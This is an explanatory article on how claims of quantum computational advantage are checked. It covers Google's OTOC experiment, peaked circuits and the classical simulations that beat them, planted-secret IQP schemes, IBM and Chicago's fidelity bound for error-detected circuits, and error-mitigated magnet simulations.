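In random circuit sampling, the same string almost never appears twice, so two machines that both work perfectly return different lists. But they should agree on an average such as an OTOC. Mi and Kechedzhi call such a result "verifiable" because another quantum computer could check it, and they add that a natural quantum system could too. They do not mean that a classical computer can confirm the 65-qubit values.

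The check therefore needs another quantum computer that is at least as accurate as Willow. Quantum advantage researcher Dominik Hangleiter argues in Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* that a better name would be "hopefully-in-the-future-verifiable". For now, the evidence for the 65-qubit values resembles the evidence for random circuit sampling. Google compared its processor with exact simulations on six sets of circuits of 18 to 40 qubits, modeled the errors and used the model to project the accuracy at 65 qubits. The projected correlation with the true values is between about 0.88 and 0.94.

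The accuracy score also does not detect errors that shift or scale every value equally. It removes the average from each set of values and rescales what is left, so it measures whether Willow captured the differences between circuits. If every measured value were 20% too low, the score would not change. Google corrects the overall scale separately, by multiplying its results by a factor estimated from the noise. A laboratory that repeated the experiment would also have to get this correction right for the numbers to match.

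A reproducible number is easier to use than a list of random strings. Google proposes to measure OTOCs in a real material and adjust a simulation on the quantum computer until it matches the measurements, which would reveal unknown properties of the material. In the two-qubit example, this amounts to measuring cos θ and working out θ. The team tested the method on 34-qubit circuits in which one gate had an unknown angle and recovered the angle correctly, although the "material" was a classical simulation. In a follow-up study, Google used data from two organic molecules that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance. Mi and Kechedzhi acknowledge that this demonstration is not yet beyond classical computers.

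*Nature*'s referees disagreed about how much the main experiment had proved (*Peer Review File*, 2025). One thought Google's approach to claiming advantage should become an industry standard. Another twice declined to recommend publication, partly because Google had not convincingly ruled out simulation by neural networks trained to represent quantum states. This referee changed position after the team restructured the paper "away from the claim of quantum advantage" and toward the physics. Google still used "quantum advantage" in the title of its own post.

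### Classical challenges to Quantum Echoes

Another referee saw a conflict in the design because a signal that fades slowly helps the quantum computer but may also let a classical program track less information. Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing group, also expected classical methods to improve. "All these speed predictions are snapshots," he said in Heise's *Google Presents New Quantum Algorithm "Quantum Echos"*.

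Google itself tested one more method, which other researchers had used to refute earlier claims of quantum advantage (Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*). The method stores a quantum state as a grid of small arrays and discards the least important entries after each step. It failed to reproduce the OTOC with a moderate amount of computation on two of Google's circuits, even though they had only 23 qubits. When the team replaced the gates with ones that link the qubits more weakly, the same program succeeded with little computation. This success makes a badly written program an unlikely cause of the earlier failure and supports Google's explanation that its circuits leave little to discard.

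The most serious challenge came in November 2026, when *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) showed how to compute first- and second-order OTOCs for typical random circuits on a line of qubits. The program exploits the chaos that was supposed to make the problem hard, because chaos gives most contributions rapidly varying phases, so they cancel. The contributions that survive mostly describe a few boundaries between simple patterns, plus short departures from those patterns. The program adds up these contributions and ignores any departure longer than a chosen limit. Its running time grows only polynomially with the depth of the circuit, and it reached higher accuracy than Google's experiment at greater depths.

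However, Google arranged its qubits in a grid, and the method does not yet extend to grids. On a line, each boundary is a single point with a manageable number of possible positions, but on a grid it is a curve, and the number of possible shapes grows faster than any polynomial. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at IBM, leave open whether Google's advantage stands. Their method's accuracy also depends on long departures being rare, which they support with theory and numerical tests but don't fully prove. In the same month, *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC(1) in 1D* (Lewis, Mele and de Wolf, 2026) gave a complete proof for first-order OTOCs on a line. Lewis works at Google, and the paper likewise makes no claim about second-order OTOCs on a grid.

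The referee's worry was therefore justified for a line of qubits. For the circuits Google ran, the published evidence still favors the quantum computer. *A simplified version of the quantum OTOC(2) problem* (2025) restates the task for theorists and conjectures that no efficient classical algorithm exists for it. The survey *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (October 2026) also found strong evidence that such problems are typically hard in the right conditions, but it appeared just before the two algorithms for a line of qubits.

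### Circuits with a hidden peak

Scott Aaronson and Yuxuan Zhang wanted a task whose answer a classical computer could check. In *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling* (2024), they proposed circuits that look random but produce one string far more often than the rest. The designer, Alice, knows this string and sends the circuit to Bob, who runs it on his quantum computer and reports the string that stands out. Alice only has to compare it with hers.

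Such a circuit is hard to build. Aaronson and Zhang started with layers of random gates, then added layers whose settings a classical computer adjusted until one string became likely. The computer has to simulate the circuit to make these adjustments, so Alice can't build one too large to simulate this way. The height of the peak also shrank exponentially as they added qubits.

*Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues, 2025) describes how BlueQubit got around this limit. The team trained a short peaked circuit, then inserted a long block of gates, U, followed by its inverse, U†. U and U† cancel, so the peak survives however long they are. An obvious cancellation would be easy to remove, so the team disguised it by changing the angles of gates, replacing groups of gates with different ones that had nearly the same effect, and swapping the positions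 of qubits throughout the circuit.

One of the largest circuits had 56 qubits and 1,917 two-qubit gates. On Quantinuum's H2 processor, the hidden string appeared in 17 of 2,000 runs. A perfect machine would have produced it about 200 times. Even so, 17 is far more than chance would give, because there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible strings and 2,000 random guesses would almost certainly all miss.

Gharibyan and colleagues found that classical methods stopped working at around 700 two-qubit gates, and they extrapolated that the largest circuits would take millions of hours on graphics processors. They called the advantage "heuristic" because they had no proof that the disguise was secure. They compared the disguise to the hash functions used in computer security, which people trust because many have tried and failed to reverse them, and they invited others to try to break it.

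### How IBM's researchers found the peak

Kremer and Dupuis (2026), in *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*, solved the 1,917-gate circuit in 4,059 seconds (about 68 minutes) on one graphics processor. Quantinuum's machine had taken just under two hours. Both researchers work at IBM, a competitor of Quantinuum, but they published their code, and anyone can check the string they found.

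Their program starts at the middle of the circuit, where U meets its inverse, and works outward. It absorbs gates from both sides into a chain of small arrays, one for each qubit. Matching gates cancel when they meet, which keeps the arrays small. BlueQubit had already tried this attack and found that it failed because the swapped qubits kept matching gates from lining up, so the arrays grew too large to handle.

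Kremer and Dupuis added a step to undo the swaps. Whenever the arrays grow past a set size, the program tries swapping neighboring qubits and keeps each swap that makes the arrays smaller. It then relabels the rest of the circuit to match. This works without information about which swaps BlueQubit made. Progress was slow at first, but after about 700 gates each round of swapping removed nearly all the growth. The hidden string appeared in about 110 of 1,000 samples from the finished simulation, 13 times as often as on the quantum processor.

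BlueQubit therefore overestimated the classical computation needed for this circuit by a factor of at least a million. The error resembles Google's in 2019, since both teams extrapolated from the methods they had tried. Peaked circuits have an additional weakness, because the cancellation that preserves the peak also makes the circuit easy to simulate. The designer has to hide that cancellation from every possible solver without destroying it.

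IBM also ran peaked circuits on its own hardware. In December 2025, better calibration let an IBM processor find the peak in circuits with 5,000 two-qubit gates in under 12 minutes, while BlueQubit estimated that its classical methods would take almost four months. By February, according to IBM, new classical methods had overtaken both companies' quantum processors. Each lead lasted only weeks or months, but because the answers were known, nobody had to argue about who had solved the problem.

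These defeats don't rule out peaked circuits in general. Kremer and Dupuis's method works only on circuits with a mirrored block, and they concede that hiding the block better might slow the method enough for a quantum computer to be faster in practice. Theorists have some evidence that random peaked circuits are hard to simulate, but *Complexity and hardness of random peaked circuits* (2025) obtains its circuits by post-selection, and how to generate them efficiently is still an open question. BlueQubit doesn't know whether the circuits it can build are as hard to simulate as the ones in the proofs.

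Kremer and Dupuis recommend circuits in which the peak comes from a problem that is hard in its own right. One proposal, Hidden Code Sampling, builds the peak from error-correcting codes. Its inventors include Bill Fefferman and Soumik Ghosh, who worked on the Chicago side of the July 2026 experiment. The difficulty of simulating these circuits on a classical computer is tied to a counting problem about random codes rather than to a disguise. Shor's algorithm for factoring also has peaks that lead to a checkable answer, but it needs a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that corrects errors as fast as they occur.

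### Planted secrets and certified randomness

The idea of hiding a secret in a circuit predates peaked circuits. In 2009, Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed a test based on IQP circuits, a family whose output probabilities are simple sums with exponentially many terms. The designer secretly chooses some of the qubits and builds the circuit so that they contain an even number of 1s more often than chance would allow. Suppose the secret is qubits 1, 3 and 4. The string 1011 has three 1s in those positions and 1010 has two, so only 1010 fits the pattern. A single string proves nothing, but the designer can detect the bias from a modest number of them. Someone who doesn't know the secret shouldn't be able to fake the bias.

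The scheme failed because the circuit revealed the secret. Hangleiter explains that an attacker can find the biased set quite easily from the circuit's description. The attacker can then use an ordinary computer to generate strings that fit the pattern and pass the test. Gregory Kahanamoku-Meyer published an attack of this kind in 2023. Bremner and two colleagues proposed a variation, and Hangleiter and David Gross helped to break that too.

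A secure version would be useful for certifying random numbers. Measurements on a quantum computer are genuinely random, so a customer who could confirm that a remote machine had sampled from the right circuit could extract random numbers from its output without trusting the machine's owner. Researchers have already done this with random circuits, but the customer's check takes as much computation as a classical simulation, which makes the protocols more complicated. A circuit with a working secret would let the customer check the output with little computation.

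Cryptographers have tests, called proofs of quantumness, that a classical computer can check and that rest on well-studied mathematical problems. But Hangleiter estimates that these need about as many qubits and operations as factoring. Designers of classically checkable experiments have therefore had to choose between tests that need a machine nobody has built and tests with a hidden structure that might help a classical solver as much as the checker. This is a reason to distrust a new small, checkable experiment until outsiders have had time to attack it, though it doesn't prove that every such experiment will fail.

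### What 100 logical qubits could change

Hangleiter thinks the verification problem can be solved with machines between today's and the ones needed for factoring. He imagines a machine with 100 logical qubits, protected well enough to run about 100,000 gates, which would take at least a thousand physical qubits. The July line circuit ran fewer than 3,000 two-qubit and T gates. Random circuits need few resources but are hard to check, and the easily checked alternative, proofs of quantumness, needs many. Hangleiter considers it "more than plausible" that some task between these two could be both run and checked on a machine of this size.

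Hangleiter suggests starting with IQP circuits, because some error-correcting codes can run their gates without much extra hardware. A fault-tolerant version could produce nearly perfect samples, which would remove doubts about whether a task remains hard at a fidelity of 0.001. But to make the samples checkable, theorists still have to find a way to plant a secret that survives attack, which he calls an open question. His argument therefore depends partly on a scheme that doesn't exist yet, and two earlier candidates from the same family have failed.

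He also describes an easier goal for people willing to trust the laboratory. Some hard circuits produce states with known symmetries, like the ones that identified the two-qubit Clifford state earlier. Errors tend to break these symmetries, so experimenters can calculate the fidelity by measuring the symmetries, without simulating the circuit. A dishonest laboratory could easily invent measurements that pass, so the method can't replace a planted secret when a stranger runs the machine. IBM and Chicago's fidelity certificate also depends on trusting the laboratory's measurements, and it certifies the computation rather than the answer.

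## IBM and Chicago's case: a lower bound on how faithfully the circuit ran

IBM and Chicago ran two versions of the same circuit. One contains only Clifford gates, so a classical computer can describe the state it should produce, and the experimenters can measure how close the machine came to that state. The other version has hundreds of T gates added, and the team had no direct way to measure its fidelity. If the machine makes the same errors in both versions, and the T gates add no errors of their own, then the fidelity of the Clifford version sets a lower limit for the hard one. Martiel and colleagues carry out doped Clifford sampling in six steps:

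1. Build a random Clifford circuit on a line or ring of qubits.
2. Add checks, each with its own extra qubit.
3. Run the circuit millions of times and keep only the runs in which no check detected an error.
4. Measure the fidelity of the Clifford state in the runs that remain.
5. Insert T gates only where they can't affect any check, and collect samples from the new circuit.
6. Work out how much fidelity the T gates could have cost, and subtract it.

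The Clifford circuit alternates layers of CZ gates between neighboring qubits with layers of random single-qubit gates. It has about as many CZ layers as qubits, which is enough to prepare any state that Clifford gates can make on this layout. The random gates produce strong entanglement, meaning correlations that prevent a simulator from treating groups of qubits separately. They also make an error likely to change the final state, and the fidelity bound depends on this.

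### How a check detects an error

A single Hadamard gate in the middle of a circuit shows how a check works. Reversing the sign of the qubit's 1 amplitude just before the gate has the same effect as flipping the qubit between 0 and 1 just after it, so doing both changes nothing.

To build a check from this fact, the experimenters prepare an extra qubit in an equal combination of 0 and 1. Controlled gates then apply the sign reversal and the flip to the data qubit only in the part of the state where the extra qubit is 1. If nothing goes wrong, the two operations cancel, the extra qubit returns to its starting state, and a final Hadamard gate and measurement give 0.

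Suppose noise flips the data qubit after the check's sign reversal but before the Hadamard gate. A flip and a sign reversal give results that differ by a minus sign depending on which comes first. This difference puts a minus sign on the extra qubit's 1 part, so the measurement gives 1. If noise instead reverses the data qubit's sign at the same point, the order makes no difference, so the measurement gives 0 and the check misses the error.

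A T gate also changes only the phase of the 1 amplitude, so a T gate before the Hadamard doesn't affect the check. After the Hadamard, it would interfere with the check's flip and cause false alarms even on a perfect machine.

| Between the check's two operations | Measurement of the extra qubit |
|---|---|
| No error | 0 |
| Noise flips the qubit before the Hadamard | 1 |
| Noise reverses the sign before the Hadamard | 0 |
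| T gate before the Hadamard | 0 |
| T gate after the Hadamard | 1 in about 15% of runs |

Errors spread between qubits in a larger circuit. If a qubit has flipped, a CZ gate preserves the flip and adds a sign reversal on the neighboring qubit, so a check attached to one data qubit can detect errors that began on others.

### Fitting the checks onto the chip

A conventional check tests a symmetry of the whole state at one moment, which can involve most of the qubits. On a chip that links only neighbors, this takes many extra gates, each of which can fail. A spacetime code avoids this by using checks that act at several times. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari (2025), in *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes*, showed how to find checks that touch only the data qubits next to each check's extra qubit. In their simulation of a 26-qubit circuit, the share of runs kept was about a thousand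 times higher than with conventional checks, and the error rate among those runs was 70% lower. They then prepared Clifford states of up to 50 qubits on IBM hardware and raised the fidelity by a factor of up to 236.

Finding the check with the fewest operations is hard in general, so the 2026 experiment used a quick approximate search. For each extra qubit, a program picks two random points on the neighboring data qubit's timeline, places an operation at each, and adds more until they all cancel. It generates up to 9,000 candidates this way, then uses a model of the chip's noise to choose the one that would leave the least noise undetected.

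The July line circuit had 27 checks, which added 454 CZ gates to the original 2,415, or about 17 per check. The team estimated that the checks detect 92% of single errors. Without checks, the measured fidelity of the Clifford circuit was 0.011, close to the 0.013 expected from the CZ error rate alone. With checks and post-selection, it was 0.32, but the team kept only 0.059% of the runs.

### Measuring the Clifford state

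The team measured these fidelities by direct fidelity estimation. Multiplying the n symmetries that describe an n-qubit Clifford state in every combination gives 2ⁿ symmetries in all, which physicists call stabilizers. Measuring a stabilizer gives +1 or −1, and on the ideal state it always gives +1. The fidelity of the state the machine actually made is the average over all of them:

F = (1/2ⁿ) × the sum of ⟨S⟩ over all stabilizers S,

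where ⟨S⟩ is the average result of measuring S.

The earlier two-qubit state, with equal amplitudes on 00 and 11, has four stabilizers. One does nothing and always gives 1. If noise reverses the sign of the 11 amplitude in one run in ten, the stabilizer that reverses the sign of both qubits still gives 1 every time. The stabilizer that flips both qubits gives −1 in a tenth of the runs, so it averages 0.8. The product of these two also averages 0.8. The mean of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.9, the fidelity calculated earlier for this error.

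Seventy qubits have about 10²¹ stabilizers, far too many to measure, but their average can be estimated from a random sample. As in an opinion poll, the precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Martiel and colleagues chose 80 stabilizers at random and ran the circuit 250,000 times for each, which left about 150 accepted runs per stabilizer. The average was 0.32, with a standard error of 0.01. These measurements took 5,551 seconds of machine time, almost six times as long as collecting the samples from the hard circuit.

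This method needs no assumptions about the kind of noise in the circuit. It counts errors in reading the qubits at the end as a loss of fidelity. Correcting for those errors raised the team's estimate for the state itself to 0.57, but the team used the lower, uncorrected figure for the certificate.

The margin of error depends on the assumption that averages over 80 random stabilizers follow a bell curve. The team also calculated worst-case limits without this assumption for the Clifford circuit and two variants, and the lowest was 0.037 at 95% confidence. That limit is very cautious, because the calculation leaves out how closely the 80 measured values agreed. Suppose, as a contrived case, that one stabilizer in 27 had a value of −1 and the rest had 0.32. A sample of 80 would miss all the −1 values about 5% of the time, but the true fidelity would still be about 0.27. The bell-curve assumption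 is therefore reasonable, although the guarantee without it is much weaker than the headline number.

### Adding the T gates

The team chooses the checks before it places the T gates. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari had found that the number of valid checks falls exponentially as a circuit gains non-Clifford gates, so starting with the T gates would leave few checks to choose from. A program then traces each check backward through the circuit and marks the places where no check would respond to a sign reversal. A T gate at any of these places commutes with every check, meaning that the gate and the check can be applied in either order with the same result. The program then removes T gates that would have no effect on the output or would duplicate others. This left 468 T gates in the July line circuit.

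Earlier designs put the non-Clifford part at the start or end of the circuit. Qiu and colleagues describe one such design, the undoped circuit, in which IBM measured a 70-qubit Clifford circuit in a non-Clifford basis. The number of non-Clifford operations in these designs grows in proportion to the number of qubits, n, but a circuit with about n layers can hold a number of T gates that grows as n². Restricting the T gates to certain places could have made the circuit easier to simulate, but Martiel and colleagues found little sign of this in 20-qubit tests.

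T gates also take no time on IBM's hardware. The processor drives a qubit with microwave pulses, and the control software carries out a T gate by shifting the phase of the pulses that follow, so the gate needs no pulse of its own. The Clifford circuit and the hard circuit therefore run on the same schedule and differ only in the settings of their pulses.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation assumes Pauli noise, in which every error is a random flip, a sign reversal, or both. In a Clifford circuit, any combination of such errors has the same effect as some pattern of flips and sign reversals on the final state. If the pattern is a stabilizer, the state doesn't change. Otherwise, the result is perfectly distinguishable from the ideal state. So every accepted run of the Clifford circuit falls into one of three groups:

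- **No fault.** The fidelity is 1.
- **A harmless fault.** An error occurred, but the final state is correct, so the fidelity is 1.
- **A harmful fault.** The fidelity is 0.

The Clifford fidelity, F₁, is therefore the share of accepted runs with no fault plus the share with a harmless one.

Adding the T gates doesn't change which faults occur or which ones the checks detect. Runs with no fault still have a fidelity of 1. A fault that used to be harmless may now damage the state, so in the worst case those runs contribute nothing. Harmful faults can't contribute less than the zero they contributed before. The fidelity of the hard circuit, F₂, must then be at least the share of runs with no fault:

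F₂ ≥ F₁ − Pr(harmless fault | accepted run).

Even on a single qubit, a harmless fault can become harmful. A Hadamard gate applied to 0 gives equal amplitudes on 0 and 1, so a flip just afterward changes nothing. A T gate between the Hadamard and the flip gives the amplitudes different phases. The flip then exchanges them, and the fidelity drops to 0.5.

To find out how common such faults are, the team simulated random errors and sorted them into harmless and harmful ones. This is easy on a classical computer because it involves only the Clifford circuit. Martiel and colleagues varied the strength and type of the noise and used the largest loss they found.

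For the ring circuit, the Clifford fidelity was 0.38(1), where the digit in parentheses is the uncertainty in the last decimal place, and the maximum loss was 0.010(1). Subtracting one from the other gives 0.37. To reach 95% confidence, the team combined a low estimate of the fidelity with a high estimate of the loss:

- Low estimate of the fidelity: 0.38 − 1.96 × 0.01 ≈ 0.360
- High estimate of the loss: 0.010 + 1.96 × 0.001 ≈ 0.012
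- Lower bound: 0.360 − 0.012 = 0.348

The published bound is 0.349, and the small difference comes from rounding. Each estimate has a 2.5% chance of not being conservative enough, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%.

| | July line circuit | Ring circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Data qubits | 70 | 64 |
| Layers of CZ gates | 70 | 73 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |
| Fidelity of the Clifford version | 0.32 | 0.38 |
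| Maximum loss from adding T gates | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Fidelity bound at 95% confidence | 0.284 | 0.349 |
| Machine time to collect the samples | 16.1 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

The maximum loss is the least certain input, because it comes from simulated noise and the real noise might fall outside the range the team tried. The bound isn't very sensitive to it, though. If the ring circuit's loss were five times as large, the bound would still be about 0.30. Martiel and colleagues also argue that harmless faults become rarer as circuits grow, because single harmless faults occur mainly near the start of the circuit. Parts of their proof assume, without showing it, that random circuits scramble errors thoroughly, but the bounds in the table don't depend on that assumption.

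The bound of 0.284 is a lower limit, and it reflects readout mistakes as well as errors in the computation. Ivezic (2026), in *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims*, warns against reading it as meaning that 72% of the accepted runs contained undetected errors. IBM overstates the result when it writes that the computation "carries enough information to certify its own quality". Calculating the bound took millions of separate runs of the Clifford circuit and a simulation of its errors, in addition to the 2,051 samples from the hard circuit and their check results.

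### Tests on circuits with a measurable fidelity

The inequality should hold for any number of T gates, and for other gates of the same type. Martiel and colleagues therefore tested it on easier versions of the July line circuit whose fidelity they could measure. Some of these used S gates, which rotate the phase twice as far as T gates. S gates belong to the Clifford set, so direct fidelity estimation works with any number of them. The control software applies them the same way as T gates.

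| Gates added | Method | Fidelity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct fidelity estimation | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 5 T | Direct fidelity estimation | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 5 S | Direct fidelity estimation | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75 T | XEB | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 75 S | Direct fidelity estimation | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 468 S | Direct fidelity estimation | 0.33 | 0.01 |

In this series of runs, the bound for the full 468 T gates was 0.278, and every measured value was higher.

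The T gate rows were much harder to obtain than the S gate rows. T gates spread the information about a state over more and more measurable quantities, each with a smaller value, so the experimenters needed more runs to distinguish each value from zero. The circuit with five T gates took 14,978 seconds of machine time, about five times as long as the Clifford circuit.

At 75 T gates, the team switched to XEB. The quantum computer collected 1,995 strings in 856 seconds. A classical computer using 56 processor threads took an average of 1,046 seconds to compute the ideal probability of a single string. XEB tends to give higher values than direct fidelity estimation when there are readout errors, because one misread qubit can turn a stabilizer's result from +1 to −1 but only reduces a string's expected XEB score to about zero. After the team corrected for readout errors, the XEB value was 0.53,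 and the Clifford fidelity in the same series was 0.56.

These tests make a large hidden loss unlikely, but they aren't precise enough to confirm a maximum loss of 0.013. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.01, so two values must differ by nearly 0.03 for the difference to be statistically significant. The tests also stop at 75 T gates. However, the August simulation by Manabe and colleagues gave a score of 0.350 for the full circuit, which is compatible with the bound under the usual XEB assumptions.

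### What the certificate assumes about noise

XEB estimates fidelity reliably only if noise is weak, similar across the chip and independent from one moment to the next. Mirror benchmarking requires the noise to be uniform within each layer of gates. IBM and Chicago's certificate allows strong and uneven noise, including errors correlated across qubits and over time, but it requires Pauli noise, the same noise in both versions of the circuit, and T gates that add no errors.

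Real errors are often small rotations that always go in the same direction, and these can reinforce or cancel one another as they pass through a circuit. To prevent this, the team surrounds each CZ gate with random flips and sign reversals that would cancel on a perfect machine, then averages the results over many random choices. This technique, called twirling, makes the errors themselves behave like random flips and sign reversals, which are known as Pauli noise. If the averaging is complete, the errors no longer interfere with one another and the bound holds exactly.

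The experiment used 50 random choices, and for some stabilizers as many as ten had no surviving runs. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that twirling each CZ gate separately may not fully suppress interference between distant qubits. They derived a second version of the bound with an extra penalty for errors that still interfere. In simulations, such errors reduced fidelity only slightly, which they attribute to the random circuit scrambling the noise on its own.

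Qubits drift over the hours an experiment takes, and the share of accepted runs fell visibly during this one. The team therefore mixed runs of all the versions together over eight hours so that drift would affect them equally. The checks are the best evidence that both circuits had the same noise. The acceptance rate was 0.059% both with and without the T gates, and the full pattern of check results was almost the same in every version.

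Martiel and colleagues also take the matching acceptance rates as evidence that the T gates add no noise, because a noisy gate would trigger more checks. But the team put the T gates where no check responds to a sign reversal, so the checks can't detect a T gate that rotates the phase by the wrong angle. The run with 468 S gates is stronger evidence, because direct fidelity estimation would have detected wrong angles, and it found no drop in fidelity. Earlier research has shown that software phase shifts can change the noise in later pulses. The team ignored this effect for its random circuits, and the S gate run suggests that it was small.

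Martiel and colleagues also consider noise that would defeat the certificate. Its faults would be mostly harmless in the Clifford circuit, so that circuit would score well and the checks would detect nothing, but the T gates would make the faults harmful. One such case could be a fixed pattern of errors, perhaps spread over many qubits and layers, that happens to leave one Clifford circuit unchanged. They reply that the gates between CZ layers are random, and changing them changes how errors spread. A large pattern that is harmless in one circuit would therefore almost certainly be harmful in another.

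The other possibility is noise that changes with the circuit so that it is always harmless. The IBM and Chicago researchers concede that post-selection can't detect this. They answer that such noise would have to depend on global properties of the circuit, not just on which gates it contains and how they are arranged. This reply is convincing if the noise is accidental, but not if the operator is dishonest.

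### What "logical qubits" means here

The experiment detected errors but did not correct them, although IBM (2026) credited a "new error correction method" and the University of Chicago called it one of the largest error correction demonstrations in the world. A code's distance is the smallest number of errors that can change the encoded information without being detected, and correcting errors requires a distance of at least 3. A distance-2 code can reveal that a single error has occurred but not which one, so the only safe response is to discard the run. Martiel and colleagues say their 27 checks come close to distance-2 behavior.

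Ivezic describes the experiment's 70 "logical qubits" as error-detected data qubits and contrasts them with the logical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 encryption. By one 2025 estimate, breaking it would take about 1,400 logical qubits, billions of non-Clifford operations and nearly a million physical qubits. The experiment's T gates are also not comparable to those on a fault-tolerant machine, where a logical T gate usually requires a specially prepared quantum state. IBM's software applied all 468 T gates by adjusting the phase of later pulses.

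### The cost of discarding runs

Martiel and Javadi-Abhari present error detection as a compromise between error correction and error mitigation. Correction needs many extra qubits. Mitigation, which removes the effects of noise from averages after the circuit has run, needs few extra qubits but exponentially many extra runs. Detection needs a moderate number of both. Unlike mitigation, detection also improves individual samples, which a sampling task requires.

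For the July line circuit, the machine ran about 3.5 million times to produce 2,051 accepted samples, or one for every 1,700 runs. Compared with the same circuit without checks, the fidelity was 29 times higher, but usable samples arrived 860 times more slowly. By the 1/F² rule, a 29-fold increase in fidelity reduces the number of samples needed to detect a signal with XEB by a factor of about 840, so detection takes about as long as it does without checks.

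The checks may even help the classical side in a contest of speed. If a simulator's work is proportional to both the number of samples and their fidelity, as Google assumed in 2019, the checks mean that a classical computer has to produce only 1/860 as many samples, though each takes 29 times as much computation. Matching the quantum computer's output then takes about 1/30 as much computation as it would without checks.

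In return, the team gets a cleaner computation. It estimates that the accepted runs were as good as if CZ gates failed only 0.018% of the time, a tenth of the chip's actual error rate. Simulation methods that rely on noise to simplify the problem are much less effective at an error rate this low. The checks also provide the evidence that noise affected the Clifford and hard circuits equally.

The number of runs needed for each accepted sample rises steeply with the size of the circuit. If a circuit had twice as many places for errors and the same error rate, the share of accepted runs would be roughly the square of the present share, or about one in three million. At the July experiment's speed of about 3,600 runs per second, the machine would produce one accepted sample every 13 minutes and would need 19 days to collect 2,051 samples. Halving the error rate would bring the collection time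 back to about 16 minutes.

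## Trust by agreement between methods: the Qedma and Algorithmiq simulations

IBM's wider claim also rests on two companion papers, neither of which has a fidelity certificate like the one for the July line circuit. Their experiments estimate an average, such as the magnetization of a model magnet, so each answer is a single number instead of a list of bit strings. No classical computer could check the hardest of these. The researchers trust them because different ways of removing noise, different noise levels and different machines gave about the same answer.

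### Estimating a noise-free average

Both teams used error mitigation, which means running a noisy circuit in several ways and combining the averages to estimate what a perfect machine would have measured. Some forms are unbiased, meaning that if the experimenters have described the noise correctly, the only error left is statistical, and more runs reduce it. Others are heuristic, because they depend on a guess about how noise changes the answer.

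Probabilistic error cancellation (PEC) is unbiased. Suppose noise flips a qubit at some point in a circuit in 10% of runs. Let a be the correct average and b the average when the flip happens. Ordinary runs then average 0.9a + 0.1b. The experimenters also do runs in which they add a flip at the same point on purpose. A real flip undoes an added one, so these runs average 0.1a + 0.9b. The right combination removes b:

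1.125 × (0.9a + 0.1b) − 0.125 × (0.1a + 0.9b) = a

The subtraction magnifies statistical errors, so this correction takes about 1.56 times as many runs for the same precision. Ten such corrections take about 87 times as many. Because the number of runs grows exponentially, Leviatan, Watad and colleagues accept in the Qedma paper, *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026), that error mitigation almost certainly can't give an advantage that lasts as circuits grow without limit.

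Zero-noise extrapolation (ZNE) takes fewer runs but is heuristic. The experimenters measure an average at the natural noise level, add random errors until the noise is twice as strong, and measure again. If the average is 0.4 the first time and 0.32 the second, the extra noise has multiplied it by 0.8. Assuming the natural noise did the same, the noise-free value is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

A real signal may not fade at one constant rate. *Probing the classical complexity of quantum dynamics experiments* (Schuster and Elben, 2026) describes a measured average as a sum of parts that noise weakens at different rates. The parts that depend on patterns across many qubits fade fastest and are also the hardest for many classical programs to track. So the signals hardest to simulate may also be the least suited to this kind of extrapolation.

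Suppose a true value of 0.5 is the sum of two equal parts, and natural noise leaves 90% of one and 50% of the other. The measurements are then 0.35 at natural noise and 0.265 at double noise, which gives an estimate of 0.462. Replacing the double-noise measurement with one at 1.5 or 2.5 times the natural noise gives 0.471 or 0.455. The three estimates are within 0.016 of one another, but even the closest is 0.029 too low.

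IBM's best-known earlier experiment of this kind simulated a magnet on 127 qubits. *Nature* published it in June 2023, in what Onodera (2024) calls "the utility paper" in *Utility-scale experiment I*. Its headline values came from zero-noise extrapolation (ZNE), as *QEMScore* (2026) notes. By August, Begušić, Gray and Chan had simulated the experiment classically. They found inaccuracies in the extrapolated values, according to the abstract in OpenTrain's *Fast and converged classical simulations of evidence for the utility*. IBM now publishes a guide, *Simulate a 127-qubit kicked-Ising model*, to approximating such a magnet's behavior on a classical computer.

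The 2023 team tested its method on Clifford versions of the circuits, whose answers are easy to compute. The Algorithmiq paper, *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), objects that such versions don't represent how the machine performs on the circuit of interest.

### Qedma's driven magnet

Qedma, an Israeli company that makes error mitigation software, studied a model magnet under regular pulses. In each cycle, the circuit rotates every qubit three times and, after each rotation, couples a third of the neighboring pairs. A material driven this way usually absorbs energy until its magnetization loses all structure, but some materials first settle into a long-lived intermediate state. In exact simulations of 21, 28 and 35 qubits, the magnetization kept oscillating in this state, with a period of four to five cycles, but the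 oscillation shrank as the magnet grew. The team wanted to know whether it would vanish in a very large magnet, but couldn't tell from these results.

Leviatan and colleagues therefore ran the model on 51 and 74 qubits of an IBM processor.

| Qubits | Cycles | Method | Average uncertainty in magnetization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 28 and 35 | Up to 30 | Exact classical simulation | None |
| 51 | 1–16 | PEC (unbiased) | 0.015 |
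| 51 | 1–30 | ZNE (heuristic) | 0.005 |
| 74 | 15–27 | ZNE (heuristic) | 0.005 |

At cycle 16, PEC took 88 minutes of machine time to reach an uncertainty of 0.021. ZNE reached 0.0056 in 9 minutes, and PEC would have needed about 21 hours to match that. The team used only ZNE after that cycle, so every 74-qubit value and every 51-qubit value beyond cycle 16 depends on ZNE, which is a heuristic.

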